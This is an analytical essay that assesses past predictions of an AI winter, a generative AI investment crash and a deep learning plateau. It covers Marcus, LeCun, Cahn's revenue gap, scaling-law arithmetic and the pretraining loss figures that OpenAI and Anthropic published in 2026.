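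The Economist built on Mullany's work in August 2024 and called the full cycle rare, estimating that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. Many others spread without a crash. Of those that fall into the trough, about six in ten never recover, which contradicts the reading of the curve that treats disappointment as a stage on the way to success. These estimates are rough because they depend on which technologies one includes and what counts as widespread use.

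Gartner presents the chart as a planning aid that helps companies avoid buying too early or giving up too soon. It uses a special symbol for technologies it expects to be "obsolete before plateau". It also has a fair reply to Mullany: the chart of emerging technologies is a small selection, so an entry may disappear only to make room for a newer one. But if a technology may pass through a phase quickly, die along the way or drop off the chart, hardly any outcome would count against the model. This makes the curve a weak basis for a forecast, though it may be acceptable in a planning aid.

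AI's own history doesn't fit the hype cycle well. Expert systems became popular and then fell out of use, and the parts that survived went by another name. Neural networks went out of favor in the 1960s and again in the 1990s before they succeeded, so anyone who saw them recover in the 1980s and expected a steady climb from there would have been badly wrong.

Gartner put generative AI at the "peak of inflated expectations" in 2023 and moved it into the "trough of disillusionment" in 2025. As evidence, it reported that companies had spent an average of $1.9 million each on generative AI projects in 2024, but fewer than 30% of the executives in charge of AI said their chief executives were happy with the return. Yet Gartner also forecast in 2025 that worldwide spending on generative AI would rise by 76%. Unhappy customers may keep spending because they fear falling behind, but such rapid growth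 makes this trough very different from the AI winter of the late 1980s.

### Forecasts of a crash since 2023

Several well-known critics have predicted that investors would abandon generative AI. They differ in how much they committed themselves.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked in an August 2023 essay what would happen if generative AI turned out to be a dud. He argued that its valuations assumed enormous future markets, and that its tendency to produce false information might have no quick fix. A year later he wrote that the bubble might be about to collapse. He had previously predicted in a magazine that it would collapse in 2025, but in August 2024 he said publicly that he had got the year wrong and the collapse was days or weeks away. He expected the technology to survive, but he thought investors would stop spending at the same rate and some celebrated startups would fold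 or be sold off in pieces.

In January 2024 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory, warned that another AI winter might begin soon, but he gave no date.

In June 2024, Jim Covello, head of stock research at Goldman Sachs, doubted that AI could earn back the roughly $1 trillion companies were expected to spend on it. He thought enthusiasm might begin to fade if important uses did not become clearer in the next twelve to eighteen months, or by the end of 2025 at the latest. He also noted that bubbles can take a long time to burst, and recommended that investors keep their shares in the companies supplying the equipment.

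The most useful argument came from someone who was not predicting a winter. David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia, calculated how much revenue AI would have to bring in to justify the purchase of chips. His June 2024 version has three steps:

1. Take Nvidia's expected annual sales of data center chips, about $150 billion.
2. Double it, because chips are only about half the cost of running a data center. The rest goes on energy, buildings and other equipment. This gives $300 billion.
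3. Double it again, because the companies that rent the computers need to make a profit too, which Cahn puts at half of their revenue. This gives $600 billion.

Nine months earlier, the same calculation had given $200 billion. Actual revenue from AI was far below either figure. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, and the owners of the chips have several years to earn the money back. But halving the answer would not have closed the gap.

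### What investors and customers did

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft increased their combined spending on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI, from roughly $250 billion in 2024 to about $400 billion in 2025. Early in 2026 they announced plans to spend a total of more than $600 billion that year. The amount of computing capacity the world adds for AI each quarter also kept growing, and that measure is harder to inflate than an announcement.

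Share prices sometimes fell suddenly. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that had apparently been cheap to train. A prediction of a crash that month would have looked right for a few weeks, but by October Nvidia had become the first company worth $5 trillion.

Revenue grew quickly from a low base. OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion in 2024 and about $13 billion in 2025. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August. These totals are small beside Cahn's $600 billion, even allowing for what cloud providers and advertisers earn from AI. Both companies also spent more than they earned.

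AI use spread more slowly than investment in AI. In a regular US Census Bureau survey, fewer than 4% of American businesses said in autumn 2023 that they used AI to produce goods or services, and about 9% said so two years later. Individuals took up AI faster than businesses. The number of people using ChatGPT each week rose from 100 million in November 2023 to 800 million in October 2025.

Marcus's forecast of a collapse within weeks was clearly wrong, and so was his earlier forecast for 2025. He deserves some credit for his forecast about startups, because in 2024 Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired the founders and many of the staff of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI respectively, leaving much weaker companies. Enthusiasm had not faded by Covello's deadline, partly because programmers had by then found an important use for AI in writing code. His advice to keep the equipment suppliers'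 shares turned out very well. Brooks's forecast of a winter can't be scored, because it could still come true.

None of this proves that the investments are sound. Prices can rise for years before a crash, and investors' willingness to keep paying doesn't close the gap Cahn measured. Someone who says in late 2026 that AI is a bubble is making a claim about future profits. Past growth in spending is weak evidence against that claim and, if anything, raises the revenue that AI will eventually have to earn.

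Predicting that AI investors will lose money is different from saying that AI has stopped improving. AI companies could build excellent systems and still lose their investors' money if competition forced them to sell the systems for little more than they cost to run. The Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American stock index, lost 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, while the number of people using the internet kept rising.

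A crash could still slow the technology. In the 1990s, speech recognition and machine learning advanced on modest budgets, because a good idea and an ordinary computer were often enough. Developers now need very large sums to train the most capable models, and they raise much of the money from investors. If that money disappeared, progress would probably suffer more than it did after 1987, even if the methods still worked.

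## Claims from 2018 to 2023 that deep learning would stall

Several researchers argued that deep learning was near its limit, years before investors began to worry about a generative AI bubble. Their main evidence was that neural networks made mistakes no person would make. They concluded that the networks lacked some ability, such as common sense, that bigger networks and more data would not provide.

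Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* disputes the argument that OpenAI's GPT models can't model the world because they make certain ridiculous mistakes that a system with that ability would never make. According to this argument, a larger version will only be something like a giant lookup table until someone adds the ability. Alexander replies that people don't have a tidy model of the world either, only something complicated and messy. If he is right, a network might have a poor model that improves with training, and its current mistakes would be weak evidence of a permanent limit.

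### Marcus's ten weaknesses

In January 2018, Marcus wrote in *Deep Learning* that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". His argument went back to a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to repeat whatever number he gave them. The numbers were in binary, with one input unit and one output unit per digit, and every training example was even. The networks learned to repeat even numbers, including some that were not in the training examples, but when he gave them 15, they output 14.

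The error came from backpropagation, which changes each weight in proportion to the input it carries. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the last input unit was always off during training, and the weights from it never changed. The network did learn to keep the last output unit off, so when given 15 (1111 in binary), it returned 14 (1110).

Marcus thought modern networks failed for the same reason: they did well on inputs similar to their training examples and broke down on less similar ones. A program that had mastered the video game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle. The average accuracy of sixteen question-answering systems fell from 75% to 36% when researchers added a distracting sentence to each passage.

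In "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal" (2018), Gary Marcus suggested that deep learning might be approaching a wall, but he gave no date. He listed ten weaknesses and qualified nine of them with "thus far". He wanted to combine deep learning with symbolic AI, not abandon it. He came closest to naming something deep learning would never do when he discussed everyday advice, such as how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes, or whether to major in math or neuroscience. "No training set will tell us that," he wrote. Chatbots that learned mostly from text now give sensible answers to both questions.

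### A winter that would begin with cars

Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher, was more confident. In a May 2018 post, republished by VentureBeat as *The AI winter is well on its way* (2018), he wrote that a winter was "almost certain" at some point, "perhaps sooner rather than later". His main reasons were that image classifiers had stopped improving much once they used about 100 times AlexNet's computation, and that self-driving cars were failing in public. He asked whether a network a thousand times bigger than AlexNet would give qualitatively better results, and answered, "Apparently not." He also took a drop in the AI researcher Andrew Ng's tweets, from 0.67 a day in 2017 to 0.26, as a sign of fading confidence.

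A week later, Piekniewski (2018) predicted in *AI winter addendum* that each death caused by a self-driving car would halve the number of venture capitalists likely to invest in AI. Taken literally, this means ten deaths would leave about one in a thousand of those investors. In his October update, *AI winter*, he argued that hype is a lagging indicator, so a sold-out research conference did not count against his forecast. That may be true, but it made the forecast harder to test.

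Skeptics were right to doubt the promised dates for self-driving cars. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018) reports that Elon Musk had promised a fully autonomous car by 2018, while General Motors was aiming for 2019 and Ford for 2021. All three companies missed their dates. Rodney Brooks had doubted such promises since 2017, and he recalls in Brooks (2023) that his January review still included a chart of the dates executives had missed. Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022. Nuro, which makes delivery robots, laid off almost half its workers between November 2022 and May 2023, according to Understanding AI's *How transformer-based networks are improving self-driving software*.

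In August 2023 regulators allowed Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise to sell driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours. Days later a Cruise taxi collided with an emergency vehicle, as Interconnects' *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI* recounts. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in 2024, but by late 2025 Waymo was selling hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week in several American cities. Driverless taxis work, but they arrived years later and in far fewer places than the executives had promised.

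Marcus had also warned that disappointing driverless cars could lead to a "sharp downturn" for the whole field. The cars did disappoint, but investment in AI still grew because investors had language models to fund. *AI Winter Sets In*, a 2019 newsletter item from Ng's education company, was a better forecast. It acknowledged the hype but reported little sign of a winter, partly because AI was already earning significant revenue. Six years later, *We're not in an 'AI winter'* (Goldman, 2025) reported some cooling but still no winter. Piekniewski gave no date for his forecast, so it could still come true, but his claim about venture capitalists was wrong.

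### The price of the next experiment

Jerome Pesenti, who led AI at Facebook, expected rising costs to limit progress. He told Wired that the cost of top experiments was growing tenfold each year and had reached seven figures (Knight, 2019). It would not rise to nine or ten figures, he said, because "nobody can afford that". He concluded that "at some point we're going to hit the wall" and that in many ways the field already had.

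Pesenti underestimated what companies would pay once the results had commercial value. In April 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, which put it in nine figures. By mid-2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was saying that models costing about $1 billion were in training. But Pesenti was right that costs could not keep growing tenfold a year. At that rate, an experiment that cost $5 million in 2019 would have cost $50 billion by 2023, and nobody spent close to that.

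Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, made a similar argument with data from 1,058 papers. They began with theory. The cost of training is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of examples. If the number of weights has to grow in step with the examples, cost grows as the square of the number of examples. Error falls at best as one over the square root of that number, so halving it takes at least four times the examples and sixteen times the computation. In general:

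computation ∝ (1 / error)⁴

Real systems needed much more computation. For image classification on ImageNet, Thompson and colleagues estimated an exponent of about 9 (95% confidence interval 7 to 13.9), which means that halving the error would take 2⁹, or 512, times the computation. When they measured computation by the number of chips, chip speed and training time, the exponent was about 14.

They used these fits to estimate the cost of future results. The best system in 2020 had an error rate of 11.5% when it made one guess per image, and had cost about $1 million to train. To get to 5%:

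1. The error has to fall by a factor of 11.5 / 5 = 2.3.
2. With an exponent of 14, computation has to rise by 2.3¹⁴, or about 100,000 times.
3. At 2020 prices, training would cost about $100 billion.

With the exponent of 9, the factor is only about 1,800 and the price is about $2 billion. An exponential curve fitted the past results about as well but gave a price of $10¹⁹, far more than the world's annual output. These estimates vary too much to predict the price reliably.

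Later systems cost much less than the trend implied. In 2022 Google's CoCa reached an error rate of 9.0%. The fitted relation with an exponent of 14 implies that this would take about 30 times the computation of the 2020 record, or some $30 million. CoCa trained for about five days on 2,048 chips, which would have cost roughly $800,000 at Google's list prices. Judging by the chips' rated speeds, CoCa used about four times the computation of the 2020 record. Much further progress toward 5% is unlikely, because about 6% of the test's labels are wrong.

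The forecast for object detection, in which a program finds and outlines the objects in a picture, did worse. The best error rate in 2020 was 46.7%, and the trend implied that reaching 34% would cost trillions of dollars and reaching 30% would cost $10¹⁵. In 2023, researchers at the Chinese company SenseTime reached 34% with a network smaller than the one that held the ImageNet record in 2020.

Thompson and colleagues offered these sums as a measure of how much more efficient the methods would have to become, not as amounts they expected anyone to pay. They predicted that researchers would either find more efficient methods or see performance stagnate. Researchers did find such methods, so this conditional forecast has held up. Developers also turned out to have far more money to spend, so the warning that computational limits would "soon be constraining" has not held up, at least as a forecast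 of stagnation.

### From a "feeling of plateau" to GPT-4

At a large AI conference in December 2019, Yoshua Bengio complained that "we have machines that learn in a very narrow way" (Mind Matters, 2019). A system that excelled at one video game couldn't play any other. The following month, BBC's *Researchers* quoted eleven people on whether an AI winter was coming. Verena Rieser, a professor in Edinburgh, described "a general feeling of plateau", and Noel Sharkey of Sheffield University preferred the term "AI autumn". Marcus said people were increasingly realizing that "current techniques can only carry us so far". But DeepMind's head of research thought the field was only scratching the surface, and Neil Lawrence of Cambridge thought it was still in its "wonder years".

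Nobody in the article named a measure or a date, so it is better evidence of the mood than of a forecast. That mood was badly timed, because in May 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. GPT-3 used much the same techniques as GPT-2 and could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic without separate training for each task. Marcus had written in 2018 that deep learning lacked a way to learn abstractions from a verbal definition. When OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words, it used the words correctly in sentences.

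In March 2022, Gary Marcus wrote in the Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He said scaling was starting to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and objected that the scaling laws measured how well a model predicts words, not how well it comprehends them. GPT-3 still made absurd mistakes. In one example from the essay, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis asked it to continue a story about someone who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and it had the person drink the mixture and die.

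OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, a year after Marcus's essay. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 scored 86% on a broad exam covering 57 subjects, compared with 70% for the previous model, GPT-3.5. On a test of common sense, GPT-4 scored 95%, up from 86% for GPT-3.5. On another test, GPT-4 produced toxic output less than 1% of the time, compared with about 6% for GPT-3.5. After pretraining alone, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at avoiding common misconceptions, and most of the improvement came from further training on people's ratings of its answers. Marcus was therefore largely right that scale alone did little for truthfulness, but wrong to suggest that reasoning and common sense were near a limit.

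### What text would never teach

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had helped create deep learning, and his objection was limited to systems trained on language alone. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he pointed out that if you push a table, an object resting on it moves too. He said that no text contains this information, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. A little over a year later, GPT-4 answered such questions correctly. LeCun's example may have been in its training data, but GPT-4 could also handle new versions with different objects.

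In June 2023 LeCun told a Paris conference that language models lacked "any understanding of the underlying reality of the real world". According to Citi Newsroom, he said an AI could pass the bar exam but couldn't load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old could learn to do in minutes. The dishwasher example has held up better. In 2025 the company Figure showed a humanoid robot loading a dishwasher, but its engineers had trained it on demonstrations of such tasks, and household robots are still rare.

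LeCun also argued mathematically that language models were "doomed". He assumed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and that the model can never recover. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still on course is then (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, that chance is 37% for an answer of 100 tokens and about 1 in 23,000 for one of 1,000 tokens.

The arithmetic is correct, but models can recover from mistakes. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* points out that a model would learn to do this if its training text included many mistakes followed by corrections, but calls it doubtful that anyone could collect enough of them. Developers later got around this shortage by training models on their own attempts with reinforcement learning. Reasoning models now often do better when they write more, whereas the formula implies that they should do worse.

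LeCun still holds his general view. In an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he says, "We're never going to get to human-level AI by just training on text," though he makes exceptions for coding and mathematics. Developers may never test the claim, since the leading models now also learn from images.

### The ten weaknesses in 2026

Marcus's list from 2018 is the most detailed of these critiques, and its items have fared very differently.

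| Weakness in 2018 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Needs huge amounts of data | Remains true of pretraining, but a trained model can pick up a new task from a few lines |
| Transfers little to new situations | Much reduced: one model can translate, write software and prove theorems |
| Can't represent nested sentence structure | No longer a practical problem |
| Struggles to infer what a text leaves unsaid | Much reduced |
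| Opaque | Remains: researchers can trace parts of a model's computation but can rarely explain a whole answer |
| Makes little use of existing knowledge | Much reduced: models absorb it from text and can look up more |
| Doesn't distinguish causes from correlations | Reduced: models reason well about familiar cases, and researchers dispute how far this extends |
| Presumes a stable world | Partly remains: a model's knowledge stops at its last training unless it can search |
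| Can't be fully trusted | Remains: models still state falsehoods confidently |
| Hard to engineer with | Remains: developers can't guarantee how a model will behave in new conditions |

Deep learning systems can now do more of what they once couldn't, and most of their remaining weaknesses concern reliability. This explains how the same company's model could help prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 and, that same month, fall short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. It also weakens the case for a wall, which depended on the gaps in ability lasting.

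In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Alexander describes giving a later version of GPT-3 the questions that Marcus had shown GPT-2 getting wrong. He also tried a similar new question each time, in case OpenAI had corrected the answers to the published ones by hand. Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, where he called his track record "remarkably good". He granted that newer models no longer failed on some of his examples, but said the general problems remained. The distinction is fair, because a model can memorize the answer to a famous question. But if models keep getting better at new questions of the same type, the general problem is shrinking too, and by 2026 they had improved a great deal.

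More recently, Marcus told Communications of the ACM that his 2022 essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. He did argue this, and nobody has refuted it, partly because developers have made so many changes besides scaling. But he also wrote that returns might already be diminishing, and readers who took that as a forecast for the next few years were misled.

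His long campaign for combining neural networks with symbolic AI gives him a better defense. In his 2022 essay, he pointed out that DeepMind's Go program paired a neural network with an old-fashioned search through possible moves. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also combined the two in a sense, since a language model helped write it and a rule-following program checked it.

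## Diminishing returns from pretraining

While critics of deep learning mostly argued from mistakes that particular networks made, researchers at the leading companies were measuring how a language model's pretraining loss, its average error in predicting text, fell as they spent more on training. The curves they fitted showed diminishing returns, so shrinking gains were already expected when reports of disappointing new models came out in late 2024. The important questions were whether the gains were smaller than the curves predicted and whether they were still worth the cost.

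### The scaling law

A common form of the scaling law is

L(C) = L₀ + a·C⁻ᵇ

- C is the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training the model.
- L(C) is the pretraining loss of a model trained with that much compute.
- L₀ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. Nobody can predict every word of a text, however much they know.
- a sets how far above L₀ the loss is for a given amount of compute. Better training methods can lower it.
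- b sets how fast the loss approaches L₀ as compute grows.

The second term, a·C⁻ᵇ, is the *reducible loss*. If b is 0.05, using ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a reduction of about 11%. Halving it takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times, because (2²⁰)^(−0.05) = ½.

If the reducible loss starts at 1, six successive tenfold increases in compute, a millionfold in total, reduce it to 0.89, 0.79, 0.71, 0.63, 0.56 and 0.50. Each increase costs ten times as much as the one before and removes slightly less loss, so the cost per unit of loss removed rises about elevenfold each time. At constant prices, a developer who started with a $100 million training run would pay $100 trillion for the last one, roughly the world's annual economic output.

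The exponent of 0.05 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, fitted curves to the losses of many models of different sizes. Their curve for compute had no L₀, but they expected it to level off eventually. By their estimate, at roughly 9 × 10²³ operations, about three times what GPT-3 took, the compute curve would start to predict a lower loss than their separate curve for training data allowed, so at least one of the curves had to fail by then. They warned that the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way.

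"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020), the paper that made scaling famous, also forecast the amount of training compute at which its own law would stop working. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twenty times that limit, and the model's loss was still falling as expected.

One reason is that the 2020 curves assumed an inefficient use of compute. Kaplan's team had recommended using most of any increase in compute to make models larger. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. With about the same compute, it outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which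 had four times as many weights but was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

An estimate of b means little without its L₀. Hoffmann's formula has an L₀ of 1.69, and its other terms imply a b of about 0.15, so halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute instead of a million. But most of Chinchilla's loss was already L₀, so by the same formula, ten times its compute would lower its total loss by only about 4%.

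OpenAI used a formula of this kind when it trained GPT-4. According to its technical report of March 2023, the company fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on code from OpenAI's internal codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. The law therefore held at least up to GPT-4's scale.

### The reports of late 2024

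On November 9, 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a much smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Some OpenAI researchers thought it was not reliably better at certain tasks, such as coding. Marcus said the same day that language models had "indeed reached a point of diminishing returns."

Two days later, Reuters described delays and disappointing results at several laboratories that were trying to beat GPT-4. Its most prominent source was Ilya Sutskever, a co-creator of AlexNet and former chief scientist of OpenAI who had left to found a rival company. He said that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. On November 13, Bloomberg reported that Orion had missed OpenAI's targets, Google's next Gemini model was below internal expectations, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was better than its predecessors but by less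 than its size and cost seemed to justify.

Sam Altman posted in response, "There is no wall." On Lex Fridman's podcast, Dario Amodei said that at every stage people had found reasons why scaling would stop, and that developers had always got past them. He thought scaling would probably continue, but admitted that he could not be sure and that nobody could explain why it worked. In early December, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said he didn't believe in a wall, but that the easy gains were gone and "the hill is steeper."

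On December 13, Sutskever told the Neural Information Processing Systems conference in Vancouver that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," but he gave no date. He argued mainly that the supply of text would run out, which is a separate problem from shrinking returns to compute.

Everyone quoted had a financial interest in whether returns from pretraining were diminishing, and none of them published a loss figure. Altman and Amodei were raising billions of dollars to build larger models, and Sutskever's new company was raising money to look for an alternative.

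### What the claim of a slowdown could mean

People on both sides were arguing about at least three different things.

One possibility was that the scaling law had broken, meaning that the new models' loss was higher than the formula predicted for the compute used. Showing this would require the curve a company had fitted to its smaller models and the final loss of the large one, and the press had neither. The reports described how well the models performed tasks, which depends only loosely on loss.

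Another claim was that the scaling law still held, but the resulting improvement was no longer worth the money. That commercial judgment depends on chip prices, the available alternatives and what customers will pay. A developer who can get the same improvement more cheaply with reinforcement learning will stop building larger models, even if their loss would have fallen as the law predicted.

The last explanation was that particular training runs had gone wrong. Reuters pointed out that runs tie up huge numbers of chips for months, that hardware often fails, and that researchers may not know how good a model is until the end. Bad settings or a software error could also produce a disappointing model. If so, repeating the run with the fault corrected should have produced a model that fit the scaling curve.

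Much of what the press reported would have been expected if the law held. By outside estimates, GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, which at b = 0.05 removes about 19% of the reducible loss. Orion used roughly ten times as much compute as GPT-4, which removes 11%. OpenAI increased compute by less the second time, so the improvement should have been smaller.

The Information also reported that Orion was about as good as GPT-4 after a fifth of its training. If the full run used ten times GPT-4's compute, Orion had used twice GPT-4's compute by then, and the rest of the run increased that fivefold. By the same formula, a fivefold increase would remove only another 8% of the reducible loss. The apparent stall after that point is therefore consistent with the scaling law, though the comparison is rough because a model partway through training usually does worse than a finished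 one trained with the same compute.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025. Altman called it "a giant, expensive model" and warned that it would not do especially well on benchmarks. OpenAI had not trained it to reason at length before answering, so its release was probably the closest anyone would get to a public test of pretraining.

GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o, the cheaper model that most ChatGPT users had at the time. It correctly answered 62.5% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, compared with GPT-4o's 38.2%, and scored 36.7% on a hard high school mathematics competition, compared with 9.3%. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released a month earlier, scored 87.3% on the same competition. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left the company, estimated that GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute.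 He found it a little better at everything, in ways that were hard to point to.

OpenAI also charged developers far more for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-4o, at $75 per million input tokens (30 times as much) and $150 per million output tokens (15 times as much). In April 2025 it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from developers within three months, because its new GPT-4.1 was as good or better for many purposes and much cheaper. In August, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT as well (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5*, 2025). Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-5 had taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, which was unusual for a new OpenAI flagship.

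OpenAI's researchers maintained that GPT-4.5 had ended up about where the scaling trend predicted. In a video about the project, they also described a rare bug in a standard routine for adding numbers that had caused several apparently unrelated problems during the run. They fixed the bug and did not blame it for the result.

Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus, and Meta never released Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with about two trillion weights that it announced in April 2025. But when Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited improvements in both pretraining and later training, and said the gain over the previous version was as large as any his team had seen. Google gave no loss figures, so outsiders could not check how much pretraining had contributed.

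### OpenAI publishes its loss figures

For two years, people argued about diminishing returns from pretraining without published figures for the pretraining loss of the leading models. Then OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wanted AI companies to use the measure in shared safety standards, and was not trying to settle the debate about scaling walls. He acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood.

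The test text was again code that the company had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, gives exact values for several later models.

To turn a loss into a probability, raise e to the power of minus the loss. For GPT-3.5, e^(−0.99) is 0.37, so the model gave the correct next token an average probability of about 37%. For GPT-6.2 Astra, e^(−0.761) is 0.47. (This is a geometric average, which counts very low probabilities more heavily than an ordinary average does.)

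| Model | Released | Loss | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Internal model | Not released; tested November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Ten percentage points in four years is a larger improvement than it may look, because the differences at each token multiply over a long text. For a typical passage of 100 tokens, GPT-6.2 Astra gives the correct continuation a probability several billion times higher than GPT-3.5 does.

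The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was the exception, and OpenAI did not reach a similar loss again until GPT-5.5 in 2026.

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data, joined at the date that gave the best fit, February 2026. The slope is 0.022 a year before that date and 0.156 a year after it. They left out the internal model because its date, unlike the others, is not a release date.

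Even the slow rate overstates progress in the years after GPT-4, because the first line includes the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. That step was about 0.08, more than the line falls over its entire length. Without GPT-3.5, the line would be close to level. The steep line is also uncertain, because it is based on a few models released within a few months. METR's range for the acceleration is roughly four to ten times, according to 机器之心.

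### Was GPT-4.5 on the curve?

These figures allow a rough check of OpenAI's statement that GPT-4.5 followed the trend. GPT-4.5's loss was about 0.034 lower than GPT-4's. If it had ten times the compute and b was 0.05, that drop should be 11% of GPT-4's reducible loss. GPT-4's reducible loss would then be about 0.31, and L₀ about 0.60. If L₀ were instead zero, as in Kaplan's 2020 fit, GPT-4.5 should have reached a loss of about 0.81, and its actual loss was well above that.

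GPT-4.5 may or may not have been on the curve, depending on a number OpenAI has not published. The value of 0.60 is hard to reconcile with the later models. If it were correct, GPT-6.2 Astra would have removed almost half of GPT-4's reducible loss, which at b = 0.05 takes several hundred thousand times the compute. OpenAI certainly didn't increase its compute by that much between 2023 and 2026.

Several things could explain the mismatch. The value of b for this code may be well above 0.05, with L₀ adjusted to match. GPT-4.5 may have underperformed. Or OpenAI may have changed something other than compute by 2026, such as its training methods or the mixture of text it trains on. The formula describes what happens when a developer adds compute and changes nothing else, but over three years every developer makes other changes too.

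### Ord's objection

The last possibility is close to an objection from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about how little scaling improves accuracy relative to its cost. Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artifact. The test consists of code, which OpenAI has emphasized more in training its recent models, so they might have become much better at predicting code without improving as much at anything else. thezvi doubts this explanation but considers it possible, especially since OpenAI admits that its held-out dataset is small.

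Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against Ord. He studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each one. He used three collections of text, containing web pages, code and miscellaneous material, all published after the models' training data ended. Models that did well on one collection generally did well on the others, and his conclusions about how loss relates to ability hardly changed when he switched between them.

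That makes Ord's explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Ivanov studied none of OpenAI's models and did not test whether one company's progress had sped up at a particular date. OpenAI also used a single dataset, and Ivanov found that individual datasets agreed with one another less consistently than his three collections did.

Comparisons of loss can also mislead when models use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. thezvi notes that OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that its graph may not correct for this. Suppose a model's average loss per token on a 1,000-token file is 0.90, for a total of 900. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well still has a total loss of 900, but its average rises to 0.947, which makes it look worse.

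If OpenAI made no correction, GPT-4o and its successors were somewhat better than the graph suggests, and part of the flat stretch is an artifact of the tokenizer change. The missing correction could explain the steep fall in 2026 only if OpenAI changed tokenizers again, in the opposite direction. Ivanov avoided the problem by adjusting his measure so that the choice of tokenizer did not affect it.

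### Anthropic's curve

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic became the second company to publish its figures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports the company's pretraining losses since the first Claude. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, also led the 2020 work on scaling laws. The two companies use different test data and different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

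Anthropic's early losses fell proportionally faster than OpenAI's. According to 机器之心, the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. It then stayed there through two more versions of Sonnet, until at least February 2025. The Sonnet models were medium-sized, and Anthropic may have had larger models with lower losses that it chose not to sell. Still, the Claude models customers were using during the late 2024 debate had stopped improving on this measure.

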